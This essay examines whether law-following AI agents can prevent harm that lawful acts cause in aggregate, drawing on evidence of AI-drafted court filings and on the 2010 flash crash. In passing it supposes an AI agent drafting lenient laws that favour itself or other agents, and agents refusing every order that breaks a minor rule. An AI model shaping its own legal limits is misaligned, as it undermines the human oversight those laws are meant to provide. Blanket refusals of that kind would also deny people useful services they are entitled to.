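These advantages matter most when a single act does the damage. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note so that a prisoner misses the medicine that protects his eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the relevant statute covers only "persons", the medical staff believed the forged note, and the state may be immune. A law-following agent would not forge the note, and the aggregation objection does not weaken this argument.

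O'Keefe and colleagues also say that obeying the law may not be enough, and that agents may need other constraints and some moral reasoning of their own.

### A floor under conduct

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, call compliance with the law a "lower bound" for safe AI, "necessary, but not sufficient". Kolt has himself raised the objection that lawful acts can add up to large-scale harm, so he evidently doesn't think it defeats the case for law-following AI. A building code that prevents fires is worth having even though it does nothing about floods. Similarly, it is worth having AI agents follow the law even though they may still do great harm together, because agents that break the law could do the same harm and commit crimes as well.

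This reply is sound, but how well it answers the objection depends on what else developers do. O'Keefe and colleagues want law to be the main focus whenever an agent needs more than loyalty to its user. In a footnote, they say they expect legal constraints to solve most of the problems that training in moral values is meant to solve. The workshop proceedings also describe law-following AI as an alternative to such training. This is a stronger claim than saying that law sets a minimum standard, and the aggregation objection does count against it. At the hypothetical public office, only an agent that weighed harm to others would drop trivial requests once a queue had formed, though even that agent would join a bank run.

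Law-following could also increase the number of agents in use. Kolt and colleagues suggest that it might make AI more attractive in fields such as health care and finance by reducing the risk of lawsuits. Suppose agents do 40 units of harm through illegal acts and 60 through lawful acts that add up. Law-following design removes the 40. If it also reassures firms enough that they use twice as many agents, the lawful harm rises to 120, more than the original total of 100. The benefits might double too, so this is not an argument for agents that break the law. But a society that adopts law-following AI may need to limit the total harm from lawful acts sooner.

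Kolt and colleagues hope that human laws will also act as a "throttle" on the speed and scale of AI activity, giving people time to notice a problem. For example, before an agent opens a medical database, developers could require it to obtain the same approval a doctor needs. This would slow activities that already require approval, but most of what agents do requires none.

### Care, nuisance and known totals

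A more ambitious reply is that, contrary to the objection's premise, legality can depend on what others are doing. Some laws set open standards, under which a judge decides what was reasonable in the circumstances, and those circumstances can include other people's conduct.

English courts have long been able to restrain acts that amount to a nuisance only in combination. In *Thorpe v Brumfitt* (1873), a judge observed that one wheelbarrow left on a path may inconvenience nobody, but a hundred may cause serious inconvenience, and none of the hundred owners can excuse himself by saying that his own does no damage. *Lambton v Mellish* (1894) concerned two rival businesses whose organs disturbed a neighbour. The judge held that a court could restrain both if each knew what the other was doing and their combined noise was a nuisance. This didn't require a common owner, plan or agreement, although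 the doctrines for aggregating cash deposits and shareholdings do in some form.

A law-following agent would sometimes have a legal reason not to add to a cumulative harm. Suppose delivery agents each send one van to wait in the same narrow street. If an agent can see from traffic data that 40 vans are already blocking the street, it may be contributing to a nuisance by sending another.

The public office is a harder case, because a court would hesitate to call a justified appeal an unreasonable interference. A single instance also rarely knows the total. If its duty depended on knowing the total, a developer would have a reason to stop its agents from finding out.

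A duty of reasonable care could remove that incentive by covering what an agent ought to have known. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest judging an agent by what a reasonable person with the same information and cognitive abilities would have expected. An agent that can check the length of a queue in a second might then have to do so. But they propose this test as a substitute for a guilty mind when an agent does something the law already prohibits, such as making a false statement to obtain property, so it wouldn't make an honest filing unlawful.

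Participants in the 2025 workshop discussed several other ways to define reasonable care for AI, but none of them deals well with harm that adds up across many acts. In the proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues describe a study of how people judge whether someone was negligent for failing to take a precaution. Jurors cared much more about how common the precaution was than about its cost or effectiveness, and language models' judgments showed the same pattern. If agents judged their own conduct this way, whatever millions of copies did would start to look reasonable because so many were doing it.

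One proposal would treat an AI as unreasonable if it caused injury more often than the average for all people and AI systems doing the same thing. Every request at the public office causes about the same delay, so no agent would be worse than average. Another proposal would require less care from a developer the more reasonably its AI behaved. That would relax the developer's duty when each agent's acts are blameless, even though the developer may be the only one able to see their combined effect.

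### The letter and the spirit

Kolt and colleagues want agents to respect the purpose of a law as well as its wording. They point out that professional rules forbid lawyers from making frivolous or abusive claims, and that judges reject absurd readings of statutes. Developers could adapt such rules for AI. An agent might then refuse to file 50 technically valid document requests if their only purpose was to exhaust an opponent.

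Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, sees a dilemma. An agent trained to follow the letter of the law may look for the nearest strategy that the wording doesn't prohibit. An agent that follows the spirit has to work out what each law is for, which takes moral and social judgement. Aligning AI with law rather than values was meant to avoid disputes about that kind of judgement.

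The dilemma is real but overstated. A judge works out the purpose of a tax law from its text, earlier cases and established rules of interpretation. This is a narrower task than deciding what would be good for society, and an AI agent could do it while leaving many moral questions undecided.

For aggregate harm, though, the purpose of a law often doesn't settle what an agent should do. The purpose of a right of appeal could support either filing every justified appeal or holding some back so that the office can decide any of them in time. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent in doubt might predict how a court would rule. A court would almost certainly let the household appeal, so an agent following this suggestion would file.

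### New limits, obeyed at once

If existing law permits acts that together cause large-scale harm, legislators can amend it. Kolt and colleagues note that the target of legal alignment then changes "automatically", whereas a company that trains its own values into a model has to decide when to revise them. The developer still has to update the AI system to follow the amended law, but adding a new instruction or filter is usually quicker and cheaper than retraining the model.

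Prompt obedience could make a large difference. In the earlier example, an activity that doubles every six months grows from 2 to 128 per cent of what society can tolerate during three years of lawmaking. If it kept growing for another year while people came into compliance, it would reach 512 per cent. Agents that complied on the first day would stop it at 128. That is still above the tolerable level, because obedience removes only the delay after a law takes effect. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge this "pacing problem", in which lawmakers react to a technology too late to control it well.

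The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about the time available. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to affect society gradually, because people and organisations adopt new technologies slowly and institutions can adapt. If the activity in the example doubled every two years, it would still be below 6 per cent when the limit passed.

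Their argument is strongest for uses that require an organisation to change how it works, such as a hospital automating its diagnoses. It is weaker for flooding a public office with requests, because a household needs only an AI assistant to file more of them, and the office receives them whether or not it has adopted AI itself. But institutions can sometimes adapt quickly. The US National Institutes of Health capped grant applications through its own rules, without waiting for Congress.

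Another worry is that AI systems may help write the laws that limit them. In 2023 a Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation, and the United Arab Emirates plans to do so nationally. Kolt imagines an agent drafting lenient cryptocurrency rules to make online transactions easier for itself or other agents. A legal limit on a total would be especially easy to weaken, since whoever drafts it chooses what to count. For instance, a limit on the number of agents rather than on their filings would look strict but achieve little.

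Kolt and colleagues give real examples of AI systems drafting laws, but none of a system favouring itself. In a democracy, people still vote on those laws, and Kolt and colleagues recommend that people keep control of consequential legal decisions. This safeguard depends on legislators understanding the draft well enough to notice what it leaves out.

### Caps need agents that comply

The fourth reply is that caps, the main alternative to law-following AI, depend on agents obeying them. Suppose the public office can handle 250,000 requests a year and allows each of its 100,000 households two. If everyone complies, it receives 200,000. If one household in ten uses an agent that opens false accounts and files ten requests, those 10,000 households file 100,000 requests and the other 90,000 file 180,000. The total is 280,000, so a queue forms. If only one household in twenty does this, the total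 is 240,000, which the office can still handle. An office with some spare capacity can therefore tolerate some agents that evade the cap.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that official AI agents might refuse to deal with any other agent that lacks an ID showing that it has passed tests of law-following. A government office that accepted automated requests only from agents with this ID would exclude most agents that invent accounts, at least online.

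The value of designing AI systems to obey the law depends on how easily officials can detect cheating. American power stations complied with the sulphur dioxide cap because monitors measured their emissions continuously and the fines were high. Designing for obedience is worth much more when each act is small and checking it costs more than the act is worth, as with many things AI agents do.

This is the most convincing of the four replies because it shows that a cap and law-following AI each make the other more useful. The objection is still partly right, because the cap is what limits the total, and law-following agents have no cap to obey until legislators set one.

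### Lessons from corporations and governments

Kolt and colleagues draw confidence from the law's long experience with multinational corporations and government bureaucracies. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that the law tries to prevent wrongdoing by such bodies as well as punish it. States grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve a company that repeatedly breaks the law. Directors breach their duty to the company if they deliberately make it act illegally, and they must watch for violations by others. Soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders. O'Keefe and colleagues see law-following AI as the next step in this tradition.

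The comparison supports their case against lawless agents. It is much less useful for lawful acts that add up to harm, because none of these measures limits what thousands of law-abiding companies do together. A power company could have a perfect legal record, with a permit for every tonne it emitted, and still add to the pollution. Congress tried to reduce acid rain by capping emissions, not by making company directors more law-abiding.

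Kolt's description of the law's record as "mixed" is therefore fair. He adds that corporations have used their legal powers to shape the law for their own, sometimes anti-social, ends. Corporations also act through people, who can object, resign or talk to a journalist. O'Keefe and colleagues rely on this point when they warn that a would-be dictator needs soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. A company run mostly by AI agents would have fewer employees who could notice that its acts added up to harm, and complain.

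### The slack in the rules

Uniform obedience can also cause harm. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues note that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. If software checked every website for compliance with the EU's data protection law, rules that regulators seldom enforce could suddenly have serious effects that legislators never intended.

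Railway staff sometimes exploit the same problem in a work-to-rule protest, following every regulation so exactly that the trains run late. If millions of agents refused every order that broke a minor rule, each refusal might be correct, but together they could stop a useful service.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents should not obey every law perfectly. But the effects of tolerating small violations also add up. Human drivers exceed the speed limit by different amounts, and the police can stop the worst of them. If every self-driving car treated five kilometres an hour over the limit as acceptable, the limit would in effect rise by that amount without any legislature voting for it.

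Law-following agents would adopt a mistaken court ruling as quickly as a good new limit. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single district judge might change how all such agents interpret a law, so that one mistaken ruling would do far more damage than it does today. They suggest giving such cases to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

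## Do lawful AI-assisted requests overwhelm courts and public offices?

Courts and councils in several countries describe something like the hypothetical overloaded public office in earlier sections. People use chatbots to write claims, complaints and appeals, most of which they are entitled to file, and staff struggle to keep up. This is the best-supported example of lawful AI-assisted acts straining institutions. Schmitz and colleagues think the strain is widespread but manageable. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, are more worried, because US federal courts cannot simply hire more judges when filings rise.

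### Eighty-four suspected cases

Schmitz and colleagues looked for agentic flooding in 13 areas of government, such as health, tax and justice, in 12 countries. They used a language model with web search to identify 2,288 services that might be affected. They then used further model calls to gather and critique evidence on these services, and a person checked the results.

To be included, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a statement from officials or a reputable outside source that AI was behind the change. Eighty-four cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three criteria. Officials attributed the change to AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources such as newspapers did so in the other 26.

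Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50. Both happened in 42, which leaves just eight cases where the only problem was the number of requests. In Germany, some of the courts that hear benefit disputes reported a 55 per cent rise in caseload in 2025, which they largely attribute to AI, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. These requests come from a fairly basic use of AI. In 87 per cent of all the cases, the AI system produced legal-sounding text and a person did the rest by hand, and Schmitz and colleagues found no sign yet of agents that work through government websites on their own.

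The paper states that its method can't show whether AI caused any of these surges or how common flooding is. The search was limited to positive cases. Only 25 of the 84 have yearly figures, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require officials in many countries and services to have made the same mistake independently. But those officials read similar news about AI, and an agency with a backlog may prefer to blame chatbots rather than its own management, so their statements are less independent than they look. The dataset could also miss many cases, because staff recognise AI in a rambling letter much more easily than in a short online form.

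Some of the surges involved unlawful acts. In Brazil, people used AI to fake medical certificates for disability benefits, which a law-following agent would refuse to do. In most cases, though, ordinary people acted in good faith.

Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest near-term risk where a successful request is worth a lot of money but applying has been hard enough to deter people. Court claims and tax returns often fit this description. The more serious cases so far include German benefit disputes, Dutch objections to property valuations, and civil claims in Britain and South Korea. Even so, they describe the overall impact as moderate.

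### Self-represented plaintiffs in US federal courts

Shah and Levy have a consistent count of filings covering the 18 years before ChatGPT, which most of those 84 cases lack. They studied more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, leaving out prisoners' petitions and organised mass litigation. Between 2005 and 2022, about 11 per cent of the cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share reached 14.5 per cent in fiscal year 2024 and 16.8 per cent in 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

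Almost all the growth came from plaintiffs rather than defendants. Cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer nearly doubled from their 2015–2022 average, to 39,167, while those in which only the defendant lacked one fell slightly. In all but six states, filings in 2025 exceeded the highest annual total before ChatGPT. The increase was concentrated in types of case that people already often brought without a lawyer, such as civil rights and foreclosure. In more specialised fields such as patents, the share barely changed.

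Each case also makes more work. Shah and Levy matched the cases in their data to 46 million docket entries, which record every motion, order and other step in a case. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158 per cent more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Most of that increase came from the greater number of cases, but entries per case also rose by 38 per cent, from 16.9 to 23.3. In cases where both sides had lawyers, entries rose by 23 per cent, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

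Judges have not visibly fallen behind. They resolve about the same share of self-represented cases within 180 days as they did before the pandemic, which now means over 4,000 cases a quarter instead of about 2,000. Outcomes have hardly changed either. Judges dismissed 63 per cent of the resolved cases, compared with 60 per cent before AI, and self-represented litigants still win fewer than 1 per cent. The courts may have had spare capacity, or judges may be giving each case less attention, but Shah and Levy's data can't show which.

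To check whether people were using AI, Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026, through a commercial detector called Pangram. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share then rose from 1 per cent in 2023 to 3.5 per cent in 2024, 10.5 per cent in 2025 and 18 per cent in early 2026. This shows that AI drafting is spreading, but the sample includes complaints by lawyers and probably contains too few by self-represented people to show that AI brought the extra plaintiffs to court. Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that, because everyone gained access to chatbots at the same time and there was no group without AI for comparison.

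Growth in self-represented suits may have slowed in 2026. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives an unconfirmed count of 29,323 such suits for 2026 by May. If that covers seven or eight months of the fiscal year, the full-year total would be between 44,000 and 50,000, an increase of 6 to 21 per cent, compared with 32 per cent the year before.

### Polished complaints that fail

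*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reports almost the same increase, based on federal filings from 2008 to 2025. Plaintiffs without lawyers brought 11.33 per cent of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.94 per cent afterwards, and the share reached 22.3 per cent in the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year. Both analyses use the same official records, so their agreement is stronger evidence for the increase than for the explanation of it.

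Cohen-Sasson also scored 12,842 complaints by self-represented litigants for signs of AI writing, mostly to see how AI-assisted complaints fare. The score combines three signs: sentences of similar length, words that AI models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the earlier rate. That left an increase of 13.9 percentage points among freely written complaints and 4.3 points among those on standard court forms.

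The flagged complaints cited more law but did worse. Among freely written complaints in cases that have ended, judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of the flagged ones and 53.6 per cent of the others. Weak cases tend to end early, so the gap may change as the rest finish. Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots supply citations when judges want specific facts, that easier drafting lets people file weaker cases, and that chatbots encourage people by agreeing with them. The data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

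Nearly 80 per cent of the flagged complaints came from plaintiffs who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70 per cent of the other complaints. Orders against vexatious litigants would therefore miss most of these plaintiffs. The high share of new plaintiffs also suggests that no one planned the total number of complaints.

Visible AI drafting is probably too rare to explain the whole rise in self-represented cases, which leaves room for other causes. If filings had stayed at their earlier average, there would have been about 35 per cent fewer of these cases since ChatGPT's release, but the share of complaints with signs of AI writing rose by only about ten percentage points, counting both free text and forms. The text sample covers only two broad categories of case, and the method misses people who asked a chatbot for advice and then wrote the complaint themselves.

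### Debt, weaker enforcement or AI?

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy neglect older reasons why people go to court without a lawyer, such as debt. US households owed $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who can't pay their credit card bills can't afford a lawyer. But creditors normally sue over such bills in state courts, and the people they sue are defendants, whose numbers fell slightly in the federal data. Debt could still lead people to file their own suits, for instance to stop a foreclosure.

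Economic downturns have increased filings before. According to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, self-represented filings rose by nearly 13 per cent between 2007 and 2013, a period that included the Great Recession. The 2025 figure is almost 80 per cent above the earlier average, so an economic explanation would have to account for a much larger increase this time.

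Weaker federal enforcement is harder to rule out as a cause. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's civil rights division had stopped bringing new cases. People those agencies would once have helped may now be filing their own lawsuits. Weaker enforcement can't explain the rise in the 2024 fiscal year, which ended before the administration changed, but the largest jump came the year after.

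Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, used as a comparison group prisoners, who file in the same courts but generally have much less access to chatbots. Across 89 court districts, the self-represented share rose 6.6 percentage points more in non-prisoner cases than in prisoner cases between 2022 and 2025, or 5.7 points more after adjusting for earlier trends. A change in how clerks record cases is unlikely to explain the difference, because it would probably have affected both groups.

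The comparison can't rule out debt or weaker consumer protection as explanations, since both affect people outside prison far more. Prisoners are also an awkward control group because about nine in ten already represented themselves, so their share could hardly rise. Zhang and colleagues still found an increase when they used log odds, a measure less sensitive to that limit.

Their breakdown by type of case is better evidence that AI played a part. Self-representation rose most where plaintiffs have to write their own complaint, for example from 26 to 38 per cent in civil rights cases. Filings did not rise in California's small claims courts, where the claim is a one-page form and lawyers may not appear. If hardship were the main cause, small claims would probably have risen too. All three researchers work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI, but their court figures come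 from public records.

AI therefore probably explains a substantial part of the rise in federal courts. Nobody has yet shown how much, or how many of these plaintiffs would not have sued without it.

### British tribunals and councils

The backlog is clearer in British employment tribunals, which hear disputes between workers and employers. IBTimes UK's *Britain's Employment Tribunal Backlog Hits 64,000 Cases as AI Drafted Claims Rise* reports that open single-claimant cases grew from 45,000 to 64,000 in the year to March 2026. By the end of June, the figure was 70,000, according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026).

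Additional claims can explain only part of the backlog's growth. Workers filed about 14,000 claims between April and June, roughly 3,000 (28 per cent) more than a year earlier. The backlog grew by about 6,000 in the same three months, so it would have grown by about 3,000 even without the extra claims. Tribunals also concluded fewer cases than a year before.

Judges see AI's influence most clearly in requests for interim relief, an emergency order that can keep a dismissed worker on the payroll until the hearing. Tribunals across Great Britain used to receive about 20 of these requests a year, and now each regional office receives about 20 a month. One health service employee used the chatbot Grok to draft a 282-page claim with 67 allegations. He then told the judge he would rely on about a tenth of them but couldn't say which.

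Redundancies in a recession usually drive tribunal claims. Judge Barry Clarke, president of the tribunals in England and Wales, says there is "absolutely no sign" of that now, and points to AI instead. Employment lawyers also mention the Employment Rights Act 2025, which seems to have prompted more people to come forward. Both could be factors, since a new right is easier to use when a chatbot can explain it.

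Councils object more to the length of complaints than to their number. Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers, estimates that a typical complaint has grown from two pages to about 20. Suppose a council receives the same 1,000 complaints a year as before, and staff need two minutes to read each page. The annual reading time would rise from 67 hours to 667, adding about four months' work for one person.

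The figures for information requests are less dramatic. Transport for London received a record 4,769 requests in 2025–26, only 5 per cent more than its previous peak. Much of the British evidence on councils and information requests comes from a single *Guardian* investigation, which other outlets have repeated and which relies heavily on the impressions of people who handle the letters.

### Mass arbitration and bulk debt suits

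Institutions faced sudden surges of claims that were cheap to file before generative AI. Many American companies require customers and workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator individually instead of joining a class action. Companies often agreed to pay most of the fees, which cost them little as long as few people filed claims. In the late 2010s, law firms began to sign up thousands of claimants at once through online advertising and software.

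The food delivery company DoorDash faced fees of about $1,900 for each courier who filed an arbitration claim. In February 2020, a federal judge ordered it to arbitrate with 5,010 of them, which meant about $9.5 million in fees before anyone had heard a case. Amazon received some 75,000 arbitration demands and in 2021 stopped requiring customers to arbitrate disputes.

Arbitration providers have since lowered the fees due at the start of a mass filing and begun handling similar claims together. Such changes can be unfair to claimants, and in *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024) a federal appeals court refused to enforce one set of mass arbitration rules for that reason. In their original contracts, the companies had relied on people not using a right they had, much like the public office in the invented example.

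Bulk debt-collection suits, by contrast, did not bring American state courts to a halt. The Pew Charitable Trusts estimated in 2020 that the number of debt suits in these courts more than doubled between 1993 and 2013, to about four million a year. The courts kept functioning because most defendants never answered and the creditor won by default. In places with data, more than 70 per cent of debt suits ended this way. Some states later demanded better evidence. New York, for instance, passed a law in 2021 requiring creditors to provide more proof of what a consumer owes.

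So an overloaded court may avoid a backlog by examining cases less closely, which harms people who would have won if a judge had looked. Steady case durations in the federal courts are therefore not fully reassuring. Georgetown Law argues that companies using AI to file debt suits in bulk are a greater danger than individuals using it to be heard.

### Who loses when offices restrict filing

Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had responded explicitly to flooding in just over half of their cases. In 14 they made filing harder, in 13 they made small changes to the service, and in 21 they introduced AI tools of their own. Each kind of response suits a different problem and excludes different people:

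| Response | More requests | Longer requests | Effect on people with valid claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | Reduces them | Little effect | Poorer people may give up |
| Limit per person | Reduces them if the office can identify applicants | No effect | Blocks anyone with more valid claims than the limit |
| Length limits and fixed forms | Little effect | Shortens them | Makes a complicated case harder to explain |
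| More staff or AI processing | Helps clear them | Helps read them | Restricts nobody, but costs money and automated systems make mistakes |

Fees are the quickest to introduce, and National Law Review's *Managing AI Complaints* calls English court fees, which range from £35 to £10,000, a potentially effective filter. In 2013 the British government introduced employment tribunal fees of up to £1,200, and claims fell by about two thirds. The share of claims that succeeded also fell, when it should have risen if the fees had mainly deterred weak claims. The UK Supreme Court struck the fees down in *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017) because they stopped people from enforcing their rights.

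Self-represented filings in American federal courts have surged despite the $405 filing fee. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who obtained a fee waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent after ChatGPT's release, so Cohen-Sasson doubts that the poorest litigants account for the increase. A higher fee might therefore deter the poorest litigants, and many of the new plaintiffs might still pay it.

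Some of those plaintiffs have a case. Nan Zhong, a software manager at Google, wanted to sue four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son. He approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations, but none would take the case. He and his son drafted the complaints with AI, and one suit has partly survived a motion to dismiss. Across the federal courts, the number of self-represented cases that settled within 180 days rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter. Some defendants may have settled just to avoid the trouble, but many plaintiffs presumably got something they would not have had otherwise.

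Length limits are often a better first step than fees. Nine out of ten of Schmitz and colleagues' cases involved longer or more complex requests. A page limit doesn't stop anyone from filing, and people can use a chatbot to shorten a letter as easily as to lengthen it. Some British ombudsmen, who investigate complaints about public bodies, have already introduced length limits, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*. TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* reports that other organisations are considering word limits or template forms.

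Where the number of valid claims has risen, as may be true in employment tribunals, only more capacity can prevent some from being turned away. Grouping claims helps if they raise the same question. Federal judges managed several hundred thousand lawsuits over allegedly faulty 3M earplugs in one consolidated proceeding, but the facts of a dismissal differ from worker to worker. AI could help staff sort and summarise claims, although current guidance prevents federal judges from using it to draft opinions.

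Schmitz and colleagues want governments to prepare before a surge, because once it arrives, fees and restrictions may be the only measures they can introduce in time. They recommend checking which services are exposed, clarifying which responses are legal, and connecting the most exposed services to digital identity systems. Reliable identification would let an office limit applications per person, as the US National Institutes of Health does with grants, though this wouldn't cap the total number of applications.

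### Whether this could become a catastrophe

None of this evidence shows a catastrophe. Schmitz and colleagues think acute operational collapse is unlikely, since governments can make filing harder if they have to. Self-represented federal filings rose by about 80 per cent over three years, much more slowly than the activity in the earlier example, which doubles every six months. This gives legislators time to act, though they may not choose to.

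The more plausible danger is a gradual loss of access. If governments responded to every surge in requests by charging fees, or judges by spending less time on each case, people would keep their legal rights but find them harder to use. That would be serious aggregate harm, but legislators could reverse it by removing the fees or paying for more judges. The evidence therefore supports the claim that lawful requests can strain an institution, but not that they will destroy one.

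Shah and Levy expect the effect to be larger in state and local courts, which handle more than 90 per cent of American civil cases, but they have not yet measured it there. To see whether the burden is growing, courts and councils could record how long staff spend on each case and whether higher courts overturn more decisions as filings rise. A rising reversal rate would suggest that judges were keeping up by deciding less carefully.

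Measuring how many filings AI causes would take an experiment. A court's help desk could offer an AI drafting tool to a randomly chosen half of the people who contact it, then compare how many from each half file a claim and how many succeed. Some people in the other half would use a chatbot anyway, so the result would understate the effect. But the experiment would measure both the extra work for the court and the number of valid claims that would otherwise not have been filed.

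## Do permitted trading and pricing algorithms destabilise markets?

Stock and futures exchanges have dealt with fast automated traders for far longer than courts have dealt with chatbots, and they record every trade. Their best-documented failure is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered in about half an hour. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by the CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and shares respectively. Can Turtles Fly's blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces its summary.

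### The crash, minute by minute

The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. One contract was worth about $50,000. The Greek debt crisis had already made investors nervous, and by 2.30 p.m. in New York the standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

At 2.32 a mutual fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts worth $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The company set its program to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, when the company sold partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

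High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They rarely hold much for long, and between 2.41 and 2.44 they sold about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they had built up. They also traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those minutes, a third of the total volume.

This activity made the fund's program sell faster. For example, if traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency firms then double the volume by passing contracts back and forth, the program sells 1,800, although no new investor has arrived to buy them. The E-mini fell about 3 per cent in four minutes. In the 14 seconds to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Offers to buy dropped below 1 per cent of their morning level, and the price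 fell another 1.7 per cent.

A second later, the Chicago exchange automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. The fund's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the other 40,000 or so mostly while prices were recovering. The size of the sale alone therefore cannot explain the crash, and it mattered more that contracts were offered for sale faster than buyers arrived.

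There was a separate crisis in individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too sharply, so that staff could check for faulty data or unexpected news. Each pause was prudent, but together they removed many of the buyers. For some sell orders, the only bids left were "stub quotes", placeholder prices that dealers post to satisfy a duty to quote and never expect anyone to accept. A few shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Over 98 per cent of the shares traded between 2.40 and 3.00 still sold within 10 per cent of their earlier price. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from the earlier price.

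### Ordinary behaviour at a bad moment

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) asked in *The Flash Crash* whether high-frequency traders behaved unusually on the day of the crash. They used records of every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before, covering more than 15,000 accounts. Among the accounts that bought and sold all day without holding much, they classed the 16 that traded most often as high-frequency traders. These 16 made up about 34 per cent of the volume on the three earlier days.

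The researchers then compared second-by-second changes in these traders' holdings with changes in the price, and found no significant change in the relationship while prices were falling. Slower traders who did similar work, called market makers in the study, did change their behaviour.

The most active trading programs probably did during the crash what they did every day, which includes buying just before the price rises and selling just before it falls. High-frequency traders made about a third of all purchases that accepted a seller's standing offer, but 58 per cent of the last such purchases before a price rise. This strategy is profitable when others trade more slowly, and it does little to support a falling market.

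They also limited how much they would hold. Together, the two groups of intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. Other investors had to buy the rest, and not enough of them were willing to in those few minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues had data only on completed trades, so they couldn't see which offers traders withdrew. Failing to detect a change also doesn't prove that there was none. But the result fits the aggregation objection well, since programs that are harmless on ordinary days can contribute to a crash without changing what they do.

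### How much of it was lawful

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, described the fund's sale as genuine hedging that made up 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume. CME had an interest in defending its market, but the regulators' summary does not allege an offence by the fund or the high-frequency firms, although it criticises the choice of program.

One trader, Navinder Sarao, did break the law by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. One of his programs typically posted five sell orders slightly above the lowest asking price. If the price moved, the program moved the orders within about half a second so that nobody would accept them. Other traders saw what looked like many sellers and lowered their prices, and Sarao bought cheaply.

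According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he activated this program about 14 times on 6 May 2010, and while it ran, its orders averaged more than 20 per cent of all sell orders waiting in the E-mini. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud for a scheme that lasted from 2009 to 2014, and to one count of spoofing on a day in March 2014. The CFTC (2016) announced that, in a parallel civil case, he also admitted manipulating the price on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he had spent four months in jail and helped the government find other cheats, and that he received a year of home detention.

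Sarao admitted to manipulating the market that day, but this does not establish that he caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, a different paper with the same main title, examined trading by the millisecond. Fortune (2016) quotes their conclusion that it is "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash. His plea agreement gives this view some support, because he ran the same program on 4 and 5 May and the market did not collapse. Conditions were worse on 6 May, so his orders may still have weakened a fragile market.

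If every program had obeyed the law, Sarao would not have placed his false orders. The fund's sale, the rapid trading between high-frequency firms and the withdrawal of buyers would still have happened, and they were probably enough to cause the crash. This makes it good evidence that mostly lawful automated acts can disrupt a market, though it did little lasting damage to the market as a whole, which closed about 3 per cent down.

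### Pauses, price bands and order limits

Exchanges now have several automatic controls that apply whoever is trading and why. National Law Review set out the American rules for shares as they stood in 2020, and Futures Fundamentals' *Market Protections of an Electronic Trade* describes those for futures. Four of them would have had very different effects on 6 May:

| Control | What triggers it | Effect on 6 May 2010 |
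|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt in shares | The S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent below the previous day's close | At today's 7 per cent level, probably a 15-minute halt before the lowest point |
| Price band for a single share | A trade would fall outside a set range around recent prices | Would have prevented sales at one cent |
| Pause in a futures contract | The price moves too far too quickly | Did stop trading in the E-mini for five seconds |
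| Maximum order size | One order is too large | Did not prevent the fund's sale |

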